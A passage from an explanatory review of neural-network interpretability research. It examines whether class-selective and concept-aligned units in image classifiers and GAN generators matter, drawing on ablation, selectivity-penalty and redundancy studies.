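How much single units matter to single classes depends partly on training. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of the Places AlexNet, accuracy stayed about the same but the maximum class drops shrank. The convolutional networks in DeepMind's selectivity ablations also used batch normalisation, so they probably contained fewer units like the bed unit than a plain AlexNet does. Batch normalisation doesn't eliminate such dependence on single units, though. The 18-layer ResNet uses it too, and removing its units still damaged single classes more than removing the rotated variables did.

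Dropout in the fifth layer had a stronger effect. The baseline network used dropout only in its fully connected layers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained another version in which each feature map of the fifth layer had a 50% chance of being dropped in every training batch. Its accuracy was 2% lower than the baseline's. The maximum class drop was much smaller for all units in that layer, and far fewer units matched a concept. Class drops increased in the fourth layer, which the researchers interpret as compensation.

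This makes sense, because a network that loses half of a layer's feature maps at every training step would often lose its information about beds if only one map carried it. Network Dissection found the opposite, with fewer object detectors in an AlexNet trained without dropout. Where dropout is applied therefore seems to matter.

### The units behind "ski resort"

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extended the argument to VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 scene classes. Bau and colleagues ablated units in its last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. For each class, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of the class's pictures that the network recognizes and the share of other pictures that it rejects. A network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50% for that class.

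The four units whose removal did most damage to "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing sets of units had the following effects:

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for the class | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important for the class | 53.5% | 52.6% |
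| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, and removing up to 20 units doesn't change this, then a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts. It would recognize 28% without the four units and 7% without the 20. Losing 56 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.15 points, but removing the 20 units lowered it by 0.7. Other classes must have lost accuracy too, as we would expect if snow and trees also help the network recognize other scenes.

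Bau and colleagues repeated the ski resort test for every class and found a similar pattern. Removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect on held-out ones, so quirks of the test images can't have influenced the ranking, though they might have influenced the search in the 2018 paper.

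A subtler problem is that every class has 20 most important units, even in a network with no specialised ones. Suppose the evidence for a class lay along a random direction, with weights $w_i$ drawn from a normal distribution, and that a typical picture of the class activated each unit in proportion to its weight. Unit $i$ would then contribute $w_i^2$ to the score, and the 20 largest of 512 contributions would still make up about 23% of the total. Removing them could be enough for other classes to score higher in many pictures. A random direction does not as easily explain why the network could still recognise a class when only those 20 units remained, though the other classes had then lost most of their evidence too. A direct test would compare the 20 units with the 20 most important rotated variables, but the main text has no such comparison.

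A separate experiment also supports the ranking. Bau and colleagues altered pictures, in ways invisible to people, so that the network misclassified them. In one case, it classified a ski resort as a bedroom. The alteration lowered the activation of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised that of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units whose activations changed most were those that the ablations had identified as important to the original class or the false one. The attacks altered only the pixels and were designed only to change the classification, not to affect particular units.

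Bau and colleagues also counted how many classes each unit was among the four most important for. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average was just under three. The units with the highest counts matched visual concepts best, and those important to only one class or none matched them less well. There was a hint of this in the earlier paper, where concept alignment was less closely related to the maximum class drop than class selectivity was.

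This finding supports Network Dissection, because the units with the clearest labels are widely useful, but it complicates the reply to DeepMind, because the most interpretable units are not the ones devoted to a single class. A snow detector, for example, helps the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and ice rinks, and might be only moderately class-selective. So in this network "interpretable" is not equivalent to "class-selective", contrary to the DeepMind post, and a weak relationship between class selectivity and importance is little evidence about the importance of units for concepts like snow.

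### Removing objects from generated pictures

Bau and several colleagues also ablated units in networks that generate images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn a list of random numbers into an image that looks like a real photograph. The generator doesn't classify images, so the researchers measured a unit's importance by what disappeared from the image when they ablated it.

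In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) fixed 20 of 512 units at zero in a generator of conference-room images. Zeroing the right 20 units for each kind of object removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedroom images were just as hard to remove. The researchers suggest that the generator treats some objects as essential to a scene.

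They had found these sets by searching for the largest effect, so the usual objection applies. The 2020 paper avoids it by choosing units for their overlap with an object. In a generator of churches, ablating the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Because the units were chosen only for their correlation with trees, the ablation was a real test of the label "tree", and the result supported it.

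*GAN Dissection* includes a random control for another kind of unit, those associated with visible flaws in generated images. The researchers picked out 20 such units by looking at each unit's ten most activating images. They generated images in which these units were highly active and compared them with real photographs, using a standard measure of distance on which lower is better. Ablating the 20 units improved the score from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People also judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablations. In this case at least, looking at a unit's most activating images, which DeepMind had warned might mislead, correctly identified units whose removal improved the generated images.

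These experiments show that ablating units with a known label can have a specific, predictable effect. They are weaker evidence about single units, because they mostly involve sets of 20. One unit in a generator of kitchens tended to be active when the picture contained a large window, but the generator could also produce large windows while the unit was inactive. A unit's effect can also depend on the surrounding image. Forcing 20 door units to be active added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so activating those units is evidently not always enough to make later layers produce a door.

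### How well selectivity predicts the damage

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared each unit's properties with how much its removal reduced overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as in DeepMind's CIFAR-10 networks, but more damage to the worst-hit class. The researchers describe the second correlation as particularly strong.

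In their November 2018 review, Barrett and colleagues describe the same correlation, about −0.22, as "relatively weak". It is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative number. They conclude that some highly selective units are critical for individual classes, but many are unimportant.

Barrett and colleagues are right about the size of the correlation. Squaring −0.22 gives 0.048, so the ranking by selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking by class damage. This is too little to support the claim by Zhou, Sun and colleagues that highly selective units are "crucial for recognizing specific classes", if the claim is about such units in general. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both overall and class-specific damage, though it doesn't measure what the unit responds to.

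But the weak correlation answers only half of the reply. It shows that a high selectivity score is a poor guide to which units matter for a class, but it doesn't show that few units matter to any class. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the maximum class drop is over 10 points for more than half of the units. The correlation may also understate the connection between selectivity and importance, because the maximum class drop is somewhat noisy and counts damage to any class, not just the one the unit prefers. A more direct test would correlate a unit's selectivity with the drop in its preferred class, which neither group reports.

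Another way around the problem of averaging is to remove many selective units together. If each matters to a different class, their effects should add up until overall accuracy falls. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed units from each of the four successive modules of a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Removing selective units first reduced overall accuracy more than random removal in the last module, but less in the three earlier ones. Morcos was one of the paper's senior researchers, and the result for the last module qualifies his earlier finding using the same measure, accuracy over all classes. But that module is closest to the output, where the network has to separate the classes anyway.

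## Whether a network needs selective units to perform well

Ablating units in a trained network shows which ones it relies on, but not whether a network needs such units to perform well. The later layers learned their weights while every unit was present, so removing one may do damage only because those weights were fitted to its signal. Another network trained on the same pictures might do just as well without any such unit. An ablation that does no harm is also inconclusive, because another unit may carry the same information, or the removed unit may have been useful only earlier in training.

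These limits also apply to recent work. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz from an audio model affected classification more than removing random neurons did. The finished model therefore uses those neurons, though a model trained differently might not need them. Retraining the network after the ablation would show whether it can recover. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) does this for single weights grouped by size rather than for selective units.

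In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos trained some networks to have less class-selective units and others to have more class-selective units, then compared their accuracy with that of ordinary networks.

### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

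The sum is the ordinary classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's predicted probability for class $c$. $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index that Morcos had used in 2018, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, and a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. The output layer is exempt because it has to be selective for the network to classify anything.

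The size of $\alpha$ determines the strength of the push. At $\alpha = -1$ the penalty cannot exceed 1, which is fairly small compared with the classification loss of ln 200, or about 5.3, for a network that guesses uniformly among 200 classes.

Leavitt and Morcos used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. They generally trained 20 networks from different random seeds at each strength. Lowering selectivity had the following effects:

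| Network and data | Mean selectivity without the penalty | Effect of lowering it on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at a selectivity of 0.22; no different from the original at 0.12; fell increasingly below 0.10 |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | not given in the main text | Rose by over 1 point |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | Unchanged when selectivity was 2.5 times lower; about 2 points lower when it was 20 times lower |
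| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.5 points lower when selectivity was 5 times lower; about 1 point lower when it was 10 times lower |

ResNet18's accuracy improved significantly at every strength tested from −0.1 to −2.5, so the gain doesn't depend on a single setting. Adding just any term to the loss wouldn't produce this gain, because rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy.

However, accuracy rose only on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, penalizing selectivity at best left accuracy unchanged, and even the weakest penalty slightly lowered VGG16's accuracy. The results for all four networks support the claim that most class selectivity is unnecessary for good accuracy, but only the results for two support the title's description of selectivity as "harmful".

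Some units can also be very selective even when the average is low. If 5% of units scored 0.9 and the rest 0.08, the mean would be 0.12, the level at which ResNet18 performed as well as it did without the penalty. The ResNet20 result is harder to explain this way, because with selectivity 20 times lower, the mean is about 0.01. If layers are of equal size, at most about 1% of units could then have a score of 1. That network had almost no selective units and still lost only about 2 points.

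The effect also depends on the layer. In an appendix to *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty to only the first three or the last three layers. Applying it to the first three improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Applying it to the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of penalty strengths, and made ResNet20 worse. They conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more detrimental, in early layers than in late ones. Network Dissection had found most of its object detectors in late layers.

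### Whether selectivity moved to other directions

The penalty applies only to single units, so a network could satisfy it and still keep its selectivity in oblique directions. When Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations, single units lost their concepts but the information remained in such directions. Training might find a similar rotation. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

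The first check used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of units in one network that best match combinations in another. Rotating a layer doesn't change the result. If the penalty only rotated the representation, a penalised network should be about as similar to an ordinary one as to another penalised one. Leavitt and Morcos found that penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18, and that the difference grew with the penalty.

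The penalty therefore does more than rotate an ordinary network's representation. But this check can't rule out that the penalty also moves some of the network's selectivity to oblique directions. The baseline is also incomplete, because it contains only pairs of penalised networks. If ordinary networks differ more from one another than penalised networks do, some of the extra distance may reflect that variation.

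In a second, more direct check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that gave the new axes the highest average selectivity, then measured the selectivity of those axes on separate images. If the penalty had only rotated selectivity away from the units' axes, a successful search would have found it. The best rotation always had more selectivity than the units, but the search recovered less as the penalty grew. The penalty therefore also reduced selectivity along directions other than the units' axes.

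The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the search recovered about the same amount of selectivity regardless of the penalty's strength. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output may limit the penalty's effect. This makes sense, because each output corresponds to a direction in the layer before it, and a network can't classify accurately unless those directions separate the classes. So the penalty may well have moved selectivity near the output from single units to combinations of them.

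A layer can also have low selectivity in every direction and still keep its information about the classes. Suppose that for cats, two units are both on half the time and both off the other half, while for dogs exactly one of them is on, each equally often. Each unit is on for half of the cats and half of the dogs, so any weighted sum of the two has the same average for both classes. Class selectivity is therefore zero in every direction, but the two units together identify the animal perfectly: they match for cats and differ for dogs, which a later layer could detect. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that correlations between units may help in this way, and cite evidence that they do so in the brain.

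A network could also lower the index without performing worse by adding a constant to each unit's activations, but Leavitt and Morcos's other experiments make this explanation unlikely. They got similar results when they penalised d′, the difference between average responses divided by the spread of the responses, which doesn't change when a constant is added. Canonical correlation analysis is also unaffected by added constants.

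### Raising selectivity

Rewarding selectivity significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest reward tested, $\alpha = 0.1$, and by $\alpha = 5$ accuracy had dropped from 51.6% to about 25%. ResNet20's accuracy fell even faster. Leavitt and Morcos describe trained networks as being on a "performance cliff", with about as much selectivity as they can have before it impairs them.

They tested other explanations for the loss of accuracy. In ResNet20, the reward left many units "dead", meaning inactive for every image. Changing the activation function to let slightly negative values through revived these units but did not restore accuracy. The reward also did not seem to lock units into the class they happened to prefer first, since nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once during training, and introducing the reward gradually made little difference.

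A simpler explanation is that the reward applies to every hidden layer. An early unit that detects edges is useful for almost every class, and making it prefer one class makes it less useful for the others. The experiment shows that a network can have too many selective units, or have them in the wrong places, but it doesn't show that selective units harm an ordinary network. The gains from the penalty are better evidence for that claim.

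Whether selectivity is harmful also depends on the pictures. In a companion study, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested networks on altered pictures. According to Meta AI's summary, networks with less selectivity performed better on pictures with distortions such as blur and noise, but were easier to fool with pictures altered for that purpose. A designer worried about such attacks might therefore want more selectivity, even if it lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat.

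### Selective units early in training

Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, studied the course of training to find out why networks acquire class selectivity if they can do without most of it. They tracked 50-layer ResNets as they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's modules during the first epoch. It fell over the next three to five epochs and levelled off in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units found in the early and middle layers of trained networks are left over from this first phase.

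They then repeated their ablations of selective and random units at different points in training, rescaling accuracy to compare a barely trained network with a finished one. In two of the three earlier modules, removing selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, while the damage from removing random units hardly changed. The trend was less clear in the other module. Selective units therefore seem to matter more at the start, but removing random units did more damage at every epoch in all three modules.

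Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective units are a crude shortcut. Early in training, the representations in the first and last modules were very similar, which suggests that the layers between them were mostly passing information along. A unit in an early layer that favoured one class could influence the output almost directly. As the network learned to use its depth, it would rely on such units less. The similarity is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers didn't test whether it causes the rise in selectivity.

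To find out whether the early rise is useful, they suppressed it. They applied the penalty to the three earlier modules at a strength of −20, far above the range that Leavitt and Morcos had found safe, and varied when it was on:

| When the penalty was on | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start of training onwards | Much lower accuracy, with no full recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 5 onwards | Almost the same accuracy as without a penalty |
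| For the first four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, with recovery by about epoch 20 |

Starting the same penalty after just one epoch also did little damage, so its strength can't be the whole explanation. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is "critical to the successful training of the network".

The last row of the table suggests that "critical" is too strong. A network that missed the early rise caught up once the penalty was removed. Lasting damage occurred only when the penalty was on from the start and stayed on. An early period without the penalty seems to let a network reach a solution that it can then keep with very little selectivity, but that is hard to reach when the penalty is on from the start.

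In the smaller ResNets, with 18 and 34 layers, the early rise in selectivity appeared only in the last two modules, but penalizing selectivity from the start still hurt performance more than penalizing it from epoch 5. The networks therefore can't all need a brief peak in selectivity throughout their early and middle layers.

These results qualify the 2020 conclusion without overturning it. At a strength of −1, Ranadive and colleagues found little difference between networks with and without a penalty, even when it was applied from the start of training. This agrees with Leavitt and Morcos, but the two studies disagree about stronger penalties. Leavitt and Morcos had usually kept the penalty on throughout training, so when a strong one reduced accuracy, they couldn't tell whether the finished network needed selectivity or only the learning process did. The later study suggests that much of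 the need for selectivity arises during learning, at least outside the last module.

The two studies aren't quite comparable because Ranadive and colleagues didn't apply their penalty to the last module. They acknowledge that this allowed them to use much stronger penalties without ruining the network. Their finding that a finished network barely needs selective units therefore applies only to the early and middle layers. Throughout training, removing the most selective units in the last module did more damage than removing units there at random.

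### Cat neurons and wheel neurons

The main objection to using these experiments against Network Dissection is that the penalty acts on selectivity for the output classes. A network might lose its cat units but keep units for wheels, fur or curves, which are closer to what Bau and colleagues and the circuit researchers described.

How far the objection holds depends on how evenly a feature is spread across classes. A curve detector that is equally active for all classes has a selectivity of 0, so it adds nothing to the penalty. A unit that responded equally to the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10, because of their wheels, and to nothing else would score 0.8. If 60 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes were furry animals, a unit that responded equally to all of them and to no others would score 0.54. Units this selective would add a lot to the penalty, and a strongly penalised network could keep only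 a few.

But real units are rarely so clean. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on wheels and 0.2 everywhere else, and wheels fill 5% of the feature map in pictures of cars and trucks. Its average activation is 0.24 for those two classes and 0.2 for the other eight, so its selectivity is 0.08. That is slightly below the average selectivity that ResNet20 could have with no loss of accuracy. The unit's strongest activations would still all be on wheels, so Network Dissection would probably label it a wheel detector. The penalty may therefore remove the cleanest feature detectors and leave many others in place.

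Leavitt and Morcos don't answer this objection directly. They come closest when they discuss Ukita's finding that units with a strong preference for lines at a particular angle are important. They accept that this shows "the importance of some types of selectivity", but point out that such a preference is far less abstract than a preference for a class. The distinction is fair, but it leaves open what happens to selectivity for features more abstract than a line and less abstract than a class. Running Network Dissection on penalised and ordinary networks would show whether the penalty also removes units for objects, parts and textures, but Leavitt and Morcos report no such comparison.

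Leavitt and Morcos's experiments show that good accuracy doesn't require much class selectivity. In its post about the work, Meta AI goes further and argues that if a network without cat neurons can recognise cats equally well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. But a network that has cat neurons may still rely on them, just as a propeller plane relies on its propellers although other planes fly without them. Leavitt and Morcos themselves acknowledge that penalised networks may learn different solutions from ordinary ones. To learn whether a particular network uses its cat neurons, researchers still have to examine that network, for example by ablating those neurons.

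## What selectivity scores and ablations can show

In its account for a wider audience, DeepMind treated class selectivity as a measure of whether people can interpret a unit, and ablation as the test of whether interpretable units matter. Both steps are doubtful, because class selectivity and concept alignment can rank the same units quite differently, and ablating a unit can have no measured effect even when the network uses that unit in every answer.

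### Three units and two scores

Imagine three units in a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The first is active almost only for pugs, which are a single class. The second is equally active for all of the roughly 120 dog breeds and for nothing else. The third responds to curves, which are equally common in every class.

The pug unit has a class selectivity close to 1. The dog unit responds to 120 of 1,000 classes, which gives it a selectivity of 880/1,118, or 0.79. The curve unit has a selectivity of 0.

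To calculate the IoU, suppose that dogs cover 1% of positions in the labelled pictures, curves 2% and pugs 0.05%. Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that its mask covers 0.5% of positions. The dog unit's mask falls entirely on dogs, and the curve unit's mask entirely on curves. Pugs cover too few positions to fill a mask, so most of the pug unit's mask comes from faint activations elsewhere, which we can assume are in places without dogs.

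| Unit | Class selectivity | IoU with "dog" | IoU with the exact word ("pug", "dog" or "curve") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pug | Close to 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Curve | 0 | Close to 0 | 0.25 |

Class selectivity depends on how the task divides pictures into classes. If ImageNet had a single class for dogs, the dog unit would score 1 without any change in what it responds to. The IoU depends on which words the labellers used and how much of the pictures each word covers. If the vocabulary contains "dog", "pug" and "curve", the curve unit outranks the pug unit. If it contains only "dog" of the three, neither unit reaches the cut-off of 0.04 for that word.

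Neither score measures how much damage an ablation would do. For example, Jumpei Ukita found in 2018 that, in shallow layers, removing units tuned to lines at a particular angle did more harm than removing untuned ones. Such lines occur in pictures of almost every class, so a unit tuned to them could easily have low class selectivity.

### Misses and false alarms

Calling a unit a "detector" suggests that it responds to most examples of a thing and to little else. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) and Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) checked this for AlexNet in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, respectively. Using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly, they counted misses (pictures of a class that fail to activate a unit) and false alarms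 (pictures of other classes that activate it).

Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer looks like a detector of monarch butterflies if we consider only its class selectivity of 0.92 and the 60 pictures that activate it most, 59 of which show monarchs. Those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures in the collection, and 72 others produce an activation of exactly zero. Lowering the activation threshold for detecting a monarch includes more monarch pictures, but also more pictures of other things. At the threshold that best balances the two, almost all the pictures that exceed it show something other than a monarch.

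This sounds worse than it is, because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the pictures. If a unit responded to all 1,241 monarchs and to just 1% of the other pictures, or about 7,200, then 85% of the pictures it responded to would still show something else. At unit 1199's best threshold, the share of monarchs above the threshold was 82 percentage points higher than the share of other pictures, which was therefore at most 18%. The unit is a poor detector, but it could still be useful to later layers that combine it with other units.

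A stricter measure is the share of a class's pictures that activate a unit more than any picture from another class does. The best hidden unit scored only 8%. But when Gale and colleagues applied the measure to the output layer, the goldfinch unit, which was among the best there, scored only 8.4% before the final step that turns scores into probabilities, even though the network had classified all of these goldfinches correctly. To classify a picture, the network compares its goldfinch score with its scores for other classes, not with the goldfinch scores of other pictures. A unit can therefore support correct classification and still score low on this measure.

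The evidence against the class selectivity index is stronger. Gale and colleagues point out that a unit active for just one of a class's 100 pictures, and for nothing else, scores 1, the same as a unit active for all 100. They also calculated the index for each unit's second-best class, which averaged 0.831 in the second fully connected layer, compared with 0.848 for the best class. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the pictures that activated it most was orangutans.

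The index is also lenient when there are 1,000 classes. This helps to explain why, of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined in that layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 but only 14 had a single class in more than 90% of their top pictures. Gale and colleagues suggest that such flaws may be one reason why Morcos and colleagues found no link between selectivity and importance. That is plausible for ImageNet but less so for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where the index is much stricter.

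But most of Gale's measures also count only output classes. A perfect dog detector would look unselective because its top pictures would come from dozens of breed classes. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues had instead asked people what the image regions that most activated a unit had in common. The choice of method can change how a unit is described. People who saw images generated to activate one AlexNet unit said "dogs", and the picture that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

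That unit was an exception. Gale and colleagues showed people panels of 100 generated images per unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the fifth convolutional layer. People had identified a much larger share of object units, 114 out of 256, in the AlexNet trained on scenes, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because that network had a different task and the raters saw regions of real photographs. Still, the 4.3% figure supports DeepMind's warning about relying on images made to maximise a unit's activation, at least when someone claims to see an object in them.

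Gale and colleagues made the most direct challenge to Network Dissection. They took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks and looked at its activations for ImageNet's school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Bus pictures activated the units more on average than other pictures did, but the two sets of activations overlapped a great deal. No single class made up as much as three quarters of any unit's top pictures.

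The IoU accounts for both misses and false alarms, since both enlarge the union, but the cut-off is a problem because a score of 0.04 allows 24 wrong pixels for every right one. Gale and colleagues suggest, as one reasonable standard, that a detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Applied to pixels, this standard would require an IoU above 1/3, because hits would make up more than a third of the union. None of the example detectors that Bau and colleagues chose to show scored above 0.293.

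Counting pixels is a harsh test, though, because a unit that outlines only a dog's head gets a miss for every pixel of the body, even if it finds every dog. Whichever standard is used, "detector" is too strong a word for most of these units, but they do respond to something more common in the named object than elsewhere. Gale and colleagues accept this, and cite the class-specific damage that Zhou's group found by ablation as further evidence.

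### When two units carry the same information

Scores describe activations, so they can only suggest which units a network relies on. The same is true of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) note that probes identify highly selective units as the most important. When they removed units, they found only a weak relationship between the units that probes identify and the units whose removal harms the network's performance.

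Ablation can miss things too. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, with equal numbers of each. Two of its units both have an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. A later neuron adds the two activations, and the network outputs "cat" if the sum is above a threshold. The table shows the network's accuracy after various ablations, for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Intact | One unit fixed at 0 | One unit fixed at its mean, 0.5 | One unit given its value from a random picture | Both units fixed at 0 |
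|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

With a threshold of 0.4, the two units are like the curve neurons that feed the circle neuron. The usual method gives each unit an importance of zero, although removing both reduces the network to guessing.

With a threshold of 1.2, the activations are the same, but fixing one unit at zero does as much damage as fixing both. A second copy of the information therefore protects a network only if the later layers can work with one copy. Ablation measures what those layers do without the unit, not how much information is left. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) make the related point that either of two identical neurons can always replace the other if the outgoing weights are adjusted.

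They also describe the opposite case, in which two units reveal the class only in combination. For example, the units' activations might match for cats and differ for dogs. Losing either unit would be disastrous, although each has a selectivity of zero. Selectivity scores for single units therefore miss information that units carry jointly, and ablating one unit at a time won't reveal information that another unit duplicates.

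Real networks show effects like those in the first row of the table. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers removed units singly and in pairs from the 20-unit first hidden layer of a small MNIST network. Removing a pair often did more damage than the two single removals added together. For one pair, more than half of the pictures of sixes were misclassified only when both units were missing.

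The researchers interpret this as redundancy, but it doesn't prove that the two units carry the same information. One might respond to the loop of a six and the other to its tail. If either clue is enough to put "six" ahead of the other digits, the network can still recognize a six after losing one unit, but not after losing both.

The sentiment neuron is a better-known example. Radford and colleagues found that it could classify film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units together. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the units available to a sentiment classifier and found that this made only a marginal difference. So the neuron is nearly sufficient for the task but not necessary, because the other 4,095 units together carry much the same information. They tested a classifier built on top of the text model, so their result doesn't show how much worse the model itself would be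 at predicting text without the neuron.

### Removing many units at once

If overlapping information hides the importance of single units, one can remove units cumulatively, in the order of their scores. Amjad and colleagues did this for fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks. They ranked units by their mutual information with the class and by a new measure of selectivity,

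$$\max_{y}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(T \mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(T)\big).$$

Here $T$ records whether the unit is on or off, $Y$ is the class, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on only for cats scores $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, and a unit that is on for five of the classes scores 1 bit. The measure depends only on whether the unit is on or off, so multiplying all the unit's activations by a constant doesn't change it.

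When Amjad and colleagues ranked all of a network's units together, their results resembled DeepMind's. In MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the units with the least mutual information did far more damage than removing units at random. The low-information units were nearly all in the first layer and supplied the simple features that the second layer needed.

Within single layers, the relationship reversed. In networks that set negative activations to zero, removing the most informative or most selective units generally did more damage than removing random units, and removing the least informative did less. Amjad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

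They suggest that this resolves the apparent conflict with DeepMind, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed the layers of their convolutional networks separately and found no relationship in the later layers. Two other differences between the studies probably matter. Removing units one at a time misses duplicated information, as the cat and dog example shows, and the DeepMind convolutional networks used batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues also found no clear relationship in their own networks with batch normalisation, or in those with a sigmoid activation function. Their positive result therefore applies to fewer kinds of network than it first appears, and the two studies may not conflict.

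The CIFAR-10 networks illustrate how much duplication a layer can contain. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 units, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring ones before the network could no longer classify anything. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so removing any one of the 250 would probably have had little effect. In the third hidden layer, by contrast, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others made almost no difference.

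One can also remove a group of units that respond to the same kind of thing. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes silencing face-preferring units throughout a network, and doing the same for other categories. The more strongly pictures had activated the silenced units, the worse the network became at recognising those pictures, with a correlation of −0.61 for the face units. Silencing face units in only the first five layers sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces compared with its response to other categories, so the later layer had not made up for the loss.

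Later layers can often compensate for an ablation if they are trained further. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two layers that mattered most in VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. They kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training images, the network was within one percentage point of its original accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among its top five guesses. It recovered almost completely even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the layer's filters. The remaining filters must still have carried most of the information the network needed, whatever its accuracy was immediately after the ablation.

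### The value that replaces a unit

In the cat and dog table, the damage from ablating one unit depends on what replaces its activation. Suppose unit $j$ has a weight $w_{jk}$ into a later neuron $k$, which has a bias $b_k$. If we fix unit $j$ at $m$, it contributes $w_{jk}m$ whatever the picture. As Amjad and colleagues note, this is the same as deleting the unit and changing the bias to

$$b_k' = b_k + w_{jk}\,m.$$

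Choosing a replacement value therefore amounts to choosing a new threshold for every neuron that receives input from the unit. With a threshold of 1.2, fixing one unit at zero lowers the sum for cats from 2 to 1, and the network misses every cat. Fixing it at the mean lowers the sum only to 1.5, and the network makes no mistakes. With a threshold of 0.4, the mean is the bad choice because it raises the sum for dogs to 0.5, which is above the threshold.

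In both rows, the intact unit still has all the information about the class, so the accuracy lost by replacing the other unit is entirely due to disturbance. The two units always agree in the unaltered network, so the later neuron never receives 1 from one and 0 or 0.5 from the other. Using the unit's value from another picture doesn't solve this, because the value is ordinary for that unit but the combination is still new. The same problem arises whenever a unit's activation is correlated with those of other units, which is normal in a trained network.

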